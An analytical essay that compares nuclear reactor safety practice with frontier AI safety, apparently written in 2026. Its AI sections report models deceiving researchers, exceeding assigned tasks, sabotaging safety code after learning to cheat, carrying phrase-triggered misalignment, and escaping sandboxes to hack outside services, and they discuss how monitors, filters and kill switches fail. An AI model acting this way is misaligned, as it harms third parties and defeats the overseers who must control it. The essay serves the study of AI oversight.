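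According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A November prediction made in February by extending the old line would have been off by about 0.1, more than the gap between those two models.

The size of the jump is clearer than its cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later stages of training. On the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly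 an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits that its code sample is small.

This is consistent with scaling laws. A scaling law predicts what a developer will get by using more compute with the same methods, and it can remain accurate while the developer finds better methods. The trend over time also reflects how much OpenAI spent, what its researchers discovered and when it decided to start a large training run. So AI has stable regularities, but they hold for a fixed training recipe, and companies compete to improve the recipe. A regulator who extended the trend of 2022 to 2025 to plan for the models of late 2026 would have planned for the wrong models. The steep part of the trend may soon flatten out if gw is right, or get steeper if AI is speeding up the research, as Pachocki expects it to, and we can't yet tell from the data which will happen.

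Pachocki also proposed that labs agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. This is the closest proposal so far to the 2,200°F cap on cladding temperature. The cap was also a surrogate, but the commissioners knew from the Oak Ridge tests roughly where cladding turns brittle. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's models became able to transform mathematics and cybersecurity at losses below 0.8, and began producing a series of new mathematical results at about 0.76. OpenAI learned this by building the models, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

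A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives every word containing the letter Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's loss is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but probably not all the subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be better than nothing, and they may be right. It would slow the growth of one ingredient of capability, but it wouldn't show how the models under the limit behave.

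### A small change with a broad effect

Once a reactor is licensed, the NRC lets its owner make many small changes without prior approval. The owner must check, among other things, that a change would not noticeably raise the frequency or consequences of the accidents already analyzed, or create a new type of accident. This works because engineers can usually trace which parts of a plant a change will affect. A different cladding alloy might turn brittle sooner than expected, as heavily used cladding did, but it will not stop the diesel generators from starting.

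The equivalent change for a model is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training for a particular job. *Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, shows how far the effects can spread. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

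The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on the eight questions selected for the main test. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave advice that could get the user killed. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to those questions. On a broader set of questions chosen before the test, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

The control experiments are more troubling for a regulator than the headline figure. When the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user say it was for a computer security class, the broad effect disappeared. The model had learned to write nearly the same code in both cases, so nobody could have judged the danger from the code alone. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present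 and otherwise seemed normal, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have passed it.

Later work produced a stronger effect and made it easier to understand. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They saw the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar in more realistic conditions. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks that the company used, then trained it on those tasks. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, and in one of them it sabotaged code for safety research 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting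 largely prevented the cheating from leading to other misbehavior.

Researchers at OpenAI, also in 2025, traced much of the original effect to a pattern in the model's internal numbers that they associated with a toxic character, like the villains in its training text. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior undid most of the damage. People can therefore study the effect's causes, and someone fine-tuning a model today would know to look for it, but Betley and colleagues found it by accident. To use the reactor owner's checklist, an engineer must be able to say beforehand which parts of the plant a change might affect, and nobody yet has such a list for a model. One reason, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), is that analysts can break a power system into generators, transformers and breakers and combine what they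 know about each, but they cannot yet divide a neural network this way.

### Exact arithmetic, and why it doesn't help much

Models are closer to deterministic than random. Training is a long list of multiplications and additions, and two runs with the same starting numbers, the same data and the same order of operations will end with identical parameters. In practice, chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the total. On an ordinary computer, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes out slightly different depending on which pair it adds first. Engineers can force a fixed order if they accept slower training. A finished model also does not corrode, as a fuel rod can. Ten years from now, the same parameters will give the same answer to the same input if the operator turns off the deliberate randomness in how the model picks words.

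Determinism helps a regulator only if there is a way to predict what a system will do without running it. The formula for decay heat gives a reactor core's heat output a month after shutdown in one line of arithmetic. But the only general way to find out what a neural network does with an input is to run it on that input. A request of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^5,000 forms, so testers will see almost none of them.

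Neither reactor engineers nor AI testers can test every condition. Engineers test some and interpolate between them, because a small increase in pressure usually produces a small increase in flow. Interpolation fails at certain thresholds, such as the point where the surface of a fuel rod suddenly dries out, and engineers have spent decades locating these thresholds. Many small changes to a request also leave a model's answer nearly the same, and evaluations would be worthless if they didn't. But a single phrase can change a model's behavior from good to bad, and testers don't know where these exceptions are.

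### What developers offer in place of the calculation

Frontier developers have therefore built their safety rules around tests of finished or nearly finished models. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a company promises stronger safeguards. The company runs evaluations to check whether a model has reached that level.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the company's thresholds. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach that level.

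People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the threshold is clearly defined. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's thresholds, which requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation of research by AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's investigation of the company and concluded that it already had. Huxiu reports that METR estimated the speedup at 1.9 times the historical trend.

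The second half of the test is even harder to apply because it depends on why progress sped up, whereas the 2,200°F limit applies regardless of why the cladding got hot. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had found an earlier acceleration, of 90%, in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) later argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, about twofold, at different times. Anthropic's recent jump might then be the same change in training methods arriving late, in which case automated AI researchers had little to do with it.

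AI companies are also starting to write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of British reactors have had to write them for decades. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments an AI company could make. It can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model would not cause one even if it could. Evaluations can support the first argument, but it stops holding as models improve. The third requires predicting how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested, and the fine-tuning experiments show why that is so hard.

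In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected to launch it in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, to handle more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels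 GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

This decision involved a real sacrifice, and it counts in favor of evaluations. The model failed because of its tendencies, which neither its loss nor a capability threshold would have revealed. But OpenAI discovered those tendencies only after it had built the model. The company also set the passing standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. A pass would have been weaker evidence than this failure, since models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

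### When the hazard begins

A license to operate a reactor can come late in the project because an unfueled reactor is harmless. Fresh fuel is only slightly radioactive, and workers can handle it in gloves. The dangerous fragments of split atoms build up only after the chain reaction starts. At Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, the NRC gave permission to load fuel in August 2022, after the company had shown that it had built the plant as approved. The first chain reaction followed in March 2023. The operators then raised the power in steps, testing the plant at each one, and commercial operation began that July.

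Releasing a model is a bit like loading fuel into a reactor, because the public can't misuse the model before then unless someone steals it. Loss of control can start much earlier. During pretraining, a model only predicts text and can't act on anything. During reinforcement learning, developers often let it run programs and use other software for practice, and a capable model can then do damage before anyone decides to release it. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed computer environment meant to contain it, and that the company had paused some of its training in response.

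OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets separate safeguards for research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. During research, for example, the company keeps models in sandboxes. OpenAI's September guidelines also call for safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

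The start of a training run is probably the right point to require approval, and it is AI's closest equivalent to fuel loading. It is also where the evidence is thinnest, because the best evidence about a model's behavior comes from testing the trained model, which does not exist yet. A developer can stop at intervals to test the partly trained model, much as Vogtle's operators ran tests on the way to full power. But the operators had calculated what each step should look like before they took it, while the AI developer doesn't learn how the model behaves until the next test and relies on the sandbox in the meantime.

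## Layers of protection and failures that defeat several at once

Reactor engineers have practiced defense in depth since the 1960s. They assume that any safeguard can fail and put others behind it. An AI developer who relies on a sandbox while training a model likewise needs another safeguard in case the sandbox fails. Defense in depth is attractive for AI because it can work even when nobody can predict exactly how an accident will unfold, but it only helps if the safeguards don't all fail at the same time.

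### Five levels, from good steel to evacuation

The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), which engineers usually cite, sorts a plant's protections into five levels, each of which takes over if the one before it fails. The report is also called INSAG-10, after the safety advisory group that wrote it.

1. Prevent abnormal operation and failures. Designers use proven materials and leave wide margins, so the steel wall of the reactor vessel is thicker than the normal pressure requires.
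2. Control abnormal operation and detect failures. If the pressure in the cooling system creeps up, a relief valve opens automatically and lets off steam before the reactor gets near its safety limits.
3. Control the accidents that the plant's design allows for. When a large pipe breaks, emergency pumps push water into the core.
4. Control severe conditions. If the core is damaged anyway, operators try to save the containment building, for example by releasing gas through a filter before the pressure cracks the walls.
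5. Limit the harm outside the plant. Local authorities tell people to stay indoors or leave, and keep contaminated food off the market.

The first four levels protect the barriers around the fuel, from the ceramic pellet out to the containment building, and the fifth applies when those barriers have failed.

The group puts prevention first because a plant is most predictable near its normal state. The fourth level came later than the first three. Research on severe accidents, much of it prompted by the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, showed that core damage usually takes a while to develop. This gives the staff time to respond, even with improvised measures such as pumping in fresh water from any source they can find.

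The group also says that a company may not use good emergency measures to justify a weak design, or keep a reactor running with one layer missing because the others are still there. Some failures have no second layer of protection. If the reactor vessel suddenly split open, the emergency pumps could not be relied on to keep the core covered, so engineers take extra care over the vessel's steel and inspect it regularly.

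The scheme is still in use. The same advisory group applied it to small modular reactors in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024).

### Why a spare pump is worth less than it looks

Engineers have three main ways to keep one failure from defeating a whole level. Redundancy means installing more equipment than the job needs, so that a second pump can run if a bearing seizes in the first. Physical separation puts the pumps in different rooms, which is meant to keep a single fire or flood from disabling both. Diversity means using different kinds of equipment, such as one pump with an electric motor and another with a steam turbine. This protects against mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance that would affect every pump of the same type.

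A plant's safety equipment needs redundancy, diversity and physical separation. Two identical pumps can fail because of the same defective gasket, even in separate rooms. Using two different designs reduces that risk, but one flood can still disable both pumps if they share a basement.

If each of two pumps fails to start once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times. The actual rate is usually higher, because some of the causes that stop one pump will also stop the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

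In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an American reliability engineer, proposed a simple way to allow for it. The beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share of each pump's failures, β, comes from causes that disable all the pumps at once. If p is the chance that one pump fails, the chance that both fail is

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at 0.001 and β at 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is about 0.0000008. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as it would if the two failed independently. Shared causes account for more than 99% of these failures.

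A third identical pump would barely change this. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut the chance of all of them failing from one in a million to one in a billion, but with the shared cause the chance stays at about one in 10,000. Cutting β from 10% to 1% would lower the original pair's chance of failure to about one in 91,000. So once a plant has a spare, its owner usually gets more safety from making the two pumps different than from buying a third identical one.

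The model is crude because a real shared cause might disable only two of three pumps. Analysts estimate β from records of equipment failing together, which is rare. The IAEA's advisers say that probability calculations handle common causes badly, and they want designers to limit these causes in advance.

They also point out that independent layers make a plant's safety easier to verify. If a plant has several independent layers, each needs to be only moderately reliable, and engineers can measure that level of reliability by recording how often equipment fails. A plant that relies on one layer needs that layer to be almost perfect, and a failure rate of one in a million is too low to measure this way.

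### The fire at Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were sealing gaps around electrical cables that ran through a wall. They checked for air leaks by watching a candle's flame. A draft pulled the flame into the foam sealant, which caught fire.

The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of which served safety equipment. Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems. The plant had plenty of spare pumps, but their cables ran close together, so one fire could disable pumps that were nowhere near it. The operators kept the core covered by lowering the pressure and using pumps intended for other jobs. The water level dropped to about four feet above the fuel, but the core was not damaged. The staff waited hours to put water on an electrical fire, and it was out within about 20 minutes once they did.

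In 1980 the NRC adopted a rule requiring plants to ensure that at least one set of the equipment needed to shut a reactor down safely would survive a fire. For example, plants could separate the cables of duplicate systems with a barrier that could resist fire for three hours, or keep the cables 20 feet apart with nothing flammable in between and install fire detectors and automatic extinguishers.

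The remedy then had a common-cause failure too. Many plants complied by wrapping their separated cables in the same insulation, Thermo-Lag, and in 1992 the NRC warned them that the material had failed fire tests.

### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake of March 11, 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the power grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 meters high flooded the site, where the defenses allowed for about six meters.

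The plant had 13 emergency diesels, and 12 stopped supplying power. If each had failed independently once in 100 demands, the odds of losing 12 would have been one in a trillion trillion. The real risk was much higher because most of the diesels and the electrical panels they fed were in basements, where one flood could disable many of them.

The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had installed some diversity in how the diesels were cooled. Most needed seawater, but three were air-cooled. Two of these stood higher up, on ground floors, and survived the flood, but they were useless because the water had reached their electrical panels in the basement. The third, at Unit 6, kept working and saved Units 5 and 6.

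Without power to cool them, the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Hydrogen from the overheated cladding exploded in the buildings of Units 1 and 3. Some hydrogen also traveled through shared ventilation pipes and exploded in the building of Unit 4, whose reactor contained no fuel. The company had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 meters at the site, but it treated the figure as provisional and did not build higher defenses.

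Only the fifth level was left. Within about a day the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometers to leave, and more than 150,000 people eventually did. The evacuation kept their radiation doses low, but it also caused deaths. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have linked more than 2,000 deaths to the disaster's aftermath, many of them elderly people and hospital patients who had to move.

In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing all their normal and backup power. The plants now keep portable pumps and generators in protected storage on site, and the industry can send more from depots in Memphis and Phoenix. Japan replaced its regulator and required much stronger defenses against flooding.

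Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), three engineers at the French reactor operator EDF, argue in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* that the accident confirmed the merits of defense in depth. Reactor operators could be expected to think so, but I think they are probably right. The 12 diesel generators did not amount to 12 layers of protection, but a portable generator stored elsewhere does add a layer.

 

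### The layers around a model

AI companies have adopted the nuclear term. OpenAI organized its November 2026 account of its safeguards under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle". The companies' layers correspond roughly to the reactor levels.

Training for safe behavior belongs at the first level, because it is meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests and stay within its assigned task. Filters and monitoring resemble the second level. An input filter checks a request before the model answers it, an output filter checks the answer, and a monitor checks a longer stretch of activity for trouble. Access restrictions limit the riskiest abilities to vetted customers. Containment, such as a sandbox around a training run, limits what a model can reach if it misbehaves anyway. Incident response covers the last two levels, from stopping the model to warning the people it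 has harmed.

The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, describes the safeguards built into models and the systems around them, along with their known limitations. It leaves out organizational security, risk governance and safety culture. The IAEA's advisers treat safety culture as a prerequisite for all five levels of protection, since careless staff can weaken every level at once.

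### Two escapes from OpenAI's sandboxes

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it.

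No court has tested those allegations yet, but OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The state also alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model in training hasn't finished learning to behave safely. But it means developers routinely run the system with a layer missing, which the nuclear rule forbids, so the remaining layers have to be better.

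OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack. Detectors now read a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

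On September 20, a research model escaped containment by exploiting a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The monitors caught it this time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. However, Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

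OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It now trains them without live internet access and uses teams of its own models to keep testing for ways to break out, so that engineers can fix the gaps these tests find. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.

OpenAI also built a central halt system, described in *Control Room*. Once someone decides to stop a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. If the halt system itself goes down, output stops too. Similarly, in many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops the rods in and shuts the reactor down.

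A halt system that stops everything when it breaks is much safer than one that leaves everything running. But that design would not help if the system seemed to be working and then failed to carry out an order to halt. Because every research job connects to the system, such a flaw would affect them all.

### Whether AI safeguards fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find out whether methods for making models safe have the same weaknesses. It begins with a calculation much like the one for the pumps. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single method, if they always failed in the same situations.

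They then compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. These conditions include a model learning early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals, a sudden jump in ability, and the kind of narrow fine-tuning that made GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated questions.

The three methods cheapest to use share almost all their weaknesses. The first trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, the second uses ratings from another AI, and the third has a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three depend on the same basic training process and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. If that assumption fails for some task, adding the second method to the first won't help much.

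Dung and Mai found other combinations more promising. They think debate and representation engineering, for example, would cover most of each other's gaps. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be safe. Nobody has shown that debate works in a frontier model. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to traits such as honesty, and adjusts them. The methods with the fewest weaknesses would require companies to give up a lot of performance or pay for a great deal of human labor.

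This analysis, which its two authors call exploratory, relied on reasoning and had no measured failure rates. It left out monitoring and access restrictions, the layers most likely to fail in different ways from training.

Different language models also often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve, and that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. A wrong answer on an exam is not a safety failure, so neither study gives a value of β for safeguards. But both suggest that a company may get less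 diversity than it hopes for by buying its monitor from a competitor.

When two models share a base model, one can also pass a trait to the other through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls and a person checking them would have found nothing wrong. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models.

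The comparison with pumps also leaves out intent. Unlike a fire, an attacker looks for the place where the cables run together. Ian McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested a model protected by filters on its input and output. The filters stopped every attempt by existing attack methods on one set of clearly harmful requests, but an attack designed to get through the layers succeeded 71% of the time. A capable model can also be the attacker and look for weaknesses that nobody listed, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out.

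How much protection a low failure rate gives therefore depends on how often the safeguard is used. One failure in 10,000 demands is impressive for a pair of pumps that a plant needs a few times a year, but a pair of filters with the same failure rate could fail every day on a popular AI model, and an attacker can keep trying.

### Layers that are not learned models

A reactor's layers of protection depend on different things. The fuel pellet's ceramic holds in radioactive fragments, the vessel relies on strong steel, and evacuation relies on roads and police. By contrast, much of an AI system's protection consists of learned models monitoring other learned models.

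Defenders of layered AI safety can fairly reply that several layers differ in kind from the others. A rule about who may use a model doesn't depend on how the model was trained. A machine with no internet connection can't send anything over the internet, however persuasive the model running on it is, and a chip can't compute without electricity. A person responding to an alarm won't make the same mistakes as a neural network, though they may make others.

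This reply is right about the kind of layer, and OpenAI's move to offline training is a real improvement for that reason. But most digital barriers are software, and finding software flaws is one of the latest models' strongest skills. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's test agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several more vulnerabilities, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It is good that testing found these flaws first, but the tests provide little evidence about a future model that is better at breaking out than the models that did the testing. Engineers don't face this problem with a containment building, because they build it for a calculated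 pressure and steam doesn't get better at escaping over time.

People can be too slow to stop an AI agent. Reactor staff can often rescue a plant because a core takes time to overheat, but an agent can do a lot in two and a half hours, so OpenAI has had to automate more of its response. It also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That may be the only way to respond fast enough, but it replaces people, one of the few layers of protection that wasn't a learned model.

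Separate alarms may also depend on the same response. Physical security at nuclear plants has this problem, according to *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*. Fences and sensors only detect or delay an intruder, so they all rely on guards arriving in time. Five AI monitors have a similar weakness if they all rely on one engineer and one switch, because a tired engineer or a broken switch could defeat all five.

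AI companies can still make their layers more independent. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research (2023) proposed having a weaker model check a stronger one's work, assuming the weaker model is not capable enough to plot against its developers. People then review the small share of work that looks most suspicious. The weaker model will miss more than a strong one would, but its failures are less likely to be deliberate. Regulators could also ask companies to switch off one layer at a time and measure what gets past the rest, which would give them something like a β, at least for the attacks that testers know how to make.

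### When a model has been copied

When an agent gets onto the internet, its model usually still runs on the developer's chips, so the developer can stop it. The halt system depends on this control, and it stops being useful if someone steals the parameters or a model copies them to a computer elsewhere. Developers deliberately give up this control when they publish open-weight models.

A copied AI model has no equivalent of a reactor's containment building. Radioactive material also spreads out and decays. Half of any iodine-131 is gone in eight days, though cesium-137 takes 30 years. A copied model doesn't weaken with distance or time, and each further copy works as well as the first. Evacuation has no obvious counterpart either, because software can reach people wherever they go.

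The remaining options are to restrict the copy's use and protect its targets. A large model needs many expensive chips, so the companies that rent out computing power might be able to find it and cut it off, at least until smaller machines can run it. Software companies can repair the flaws it would exploit, and laboratories that make DNA to order can check their customers' orders. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024) call such measures societal adaptation, and argue that countries will need them because restrictions on developers eventually stop working as powerful AI becomes cheaper to build.

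Some emergency response for AI has begun on a small scale. KSL reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Those organizations can change their passwords and check their systems, much as people near a reactor can stay indoors. But officials plan and practice evacuation routes for a known area in advance, while OpenAI had to find out whom to warn after the unauthorized activity had occurred.

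## How reactor risk is calculated from lists of failures

Defense in depth does not specify how many layers a plant needs. The owner could always add another pump or a higher flood wall, and a regulator choosing between them would want to know which would prevent more accidents. Analysts try to calculate this using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the ways a reactor could fail, estimate how often each would happen, and add up the estimates.

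In 1981, the American risk analysts John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan reduced probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Deterministic licensing leaves out likelihood and mostly assumes that only one piece of safety equipment fails at a time. In a PRA, analysts can include any number of simultaneous failures, as long as they assign each one a probability.

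### A blackout, worked through

The analyst begins with an initiating event, which is anything that upsets normal operation and forces the safety systems to act. A pipe breaks, a pump stops, or a storm brings down the power lines. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. (This example uses invented numbers of a realistic size.)

The control rods stop the chain reaction, but the core still needs cooling. The analyst draws what could happen next as an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system works or fails. If the backup generators start, they run the cooling pumps and the core is safe. If they fail, which happens 1 time in 1,000, the plant depends on cooling that works without them, such as a steam-driven pump. This cooling fails 1 time in 10, and the core then overheats.

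0.03 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000003

This sequence should therefore damage the core 3 times in a million reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

The probability of each failure has to account for everything that has already gone wrong. For example, an electric pump may be very reliable on an ordinary day, but it fails every time in a blackout.

The 1 in 1,000 and the 1 in 10 come from fault trees. Unlike an event tree, which runs forward from an upset, a fault tree runs backward from a failed system to the parts and people that could have made it fail. If the system fails only when every part fails, the analyst joins the parts with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities of failure. If any one failure is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and adds the probabilities, provided they are small.

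The two generators sit under an AND gate. If each fails once in 100 starts and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, the pair fails about 1 time in 1,000. The steam pump sits under an OR gate. If it breaks down 4 times in 100, is out for repair 1 time in 100, and is useless 5 times in 100 because of operator error, the total is 10 in 100.

A computer then combines the trees and looks for minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to damage the core, so that the core would survive if any one of them had not happened. If we treat the generators as a single item, this sequence has three:

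- The grid fails, the generators fail and the operators make a mistake: 1.5 in a million per year.
- The grid fails, the generators fail and the steam pump breaks down: 1.2 in a million.
- The grid fails, the generators fail and the steam pump is out for repair: 0.3 in a million.

Half the risk in this sequence involves operator error, so better training might be a good place to start.

A real assessment has thousands of sequences. Their sum is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year:

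core damage frequency = Σ (frequency of initiating event × probability that the safety systems then fail to protect the core)

A full PRA goes on to estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

### How the uncertainty carries through

Some of the inputs are easy to find. Plants test their generators regularly, so an analyst can count how many of thousands of starts failed. For a rarer part, the analyst may begin with an estimate based on the record of similar parts elsewhere, sometimes outside the nuclear industry, and adjust it as the plant gains its own experience.

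The probability of human error is harder to estimate, and much of the estimate is expert judgment. Analysts start with a basic error rate for a type of task, such as reading a gauge or opening a valve, and raise it if the operators would be under stress, short of time or working with confusing instruments.

Analysts therefore give each input a range. Suppose they are 90% sure that the frequency of grid failure is within a factor of 2 of the true value, the generator figure within a factor of 3, and the figure for the remaining cooling within a factor of 5. If all three were wrong in the same direction by that much, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. That is unlikely if the errors are independent. For the bell-shaped distributions that analysts usually assume on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is

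e^√[(ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 5)²] ≈ 8

The 90% range for the sequence therefore runs from about 0.4 to 24 in a million. The median, or middle value, is still 3 in a million, but the average is between 6 and 7 in a million because the possible values extend much further above the median than below it. If the errors aren't independent, perhaps because one overconfident engineer supplied all three numbers, the true range is wider.

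### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC wanted such a calculation partly because it had frightened people by describing a severe accident without calculating its probability. Its 1957 report, WASH-740, found that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency polled experts and estimated that such an accident would happen about once in a million years at any one reactor, but conceded that nobody would ever be able to say exactly how unlikely it was.

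A 1965 update found even worse consequences because reactors had become larger. According to *WASH-1400*, a short history published by the NRC (Bartel, 2016), the AEC hired a California company to calculate accident probabilities that would put these findings in context. The company's estimates ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC found these too optimistic to believe and never published the update.

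Engineers had better tools by the end of the 1960s. They had used fault trees on the Minuteman missile, and Garrick had drawn a fairly sophisticated one for a reactor in a doctoral dissertation. Then Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the 1965 update. The AEC refused but promised a new study, and chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead it. Rasmussen warned the agency that the results might not be very accurate.

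The work took three years, about 70 person-years and $4 million. Rasmussen's team analyzed two light-water reactors in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980. They used event trees to lay out possible accidents and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. To estimate the harm, they ran 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population.

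The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year of a melt somewhere in the country. This was higher than most experts had expected, but the study also found that most melts would do little harm outside the plant. It estimated that a reactor accident killing 1,000 or more people was about as likely, across all 100 reactors, as a meteor strike killing that many.

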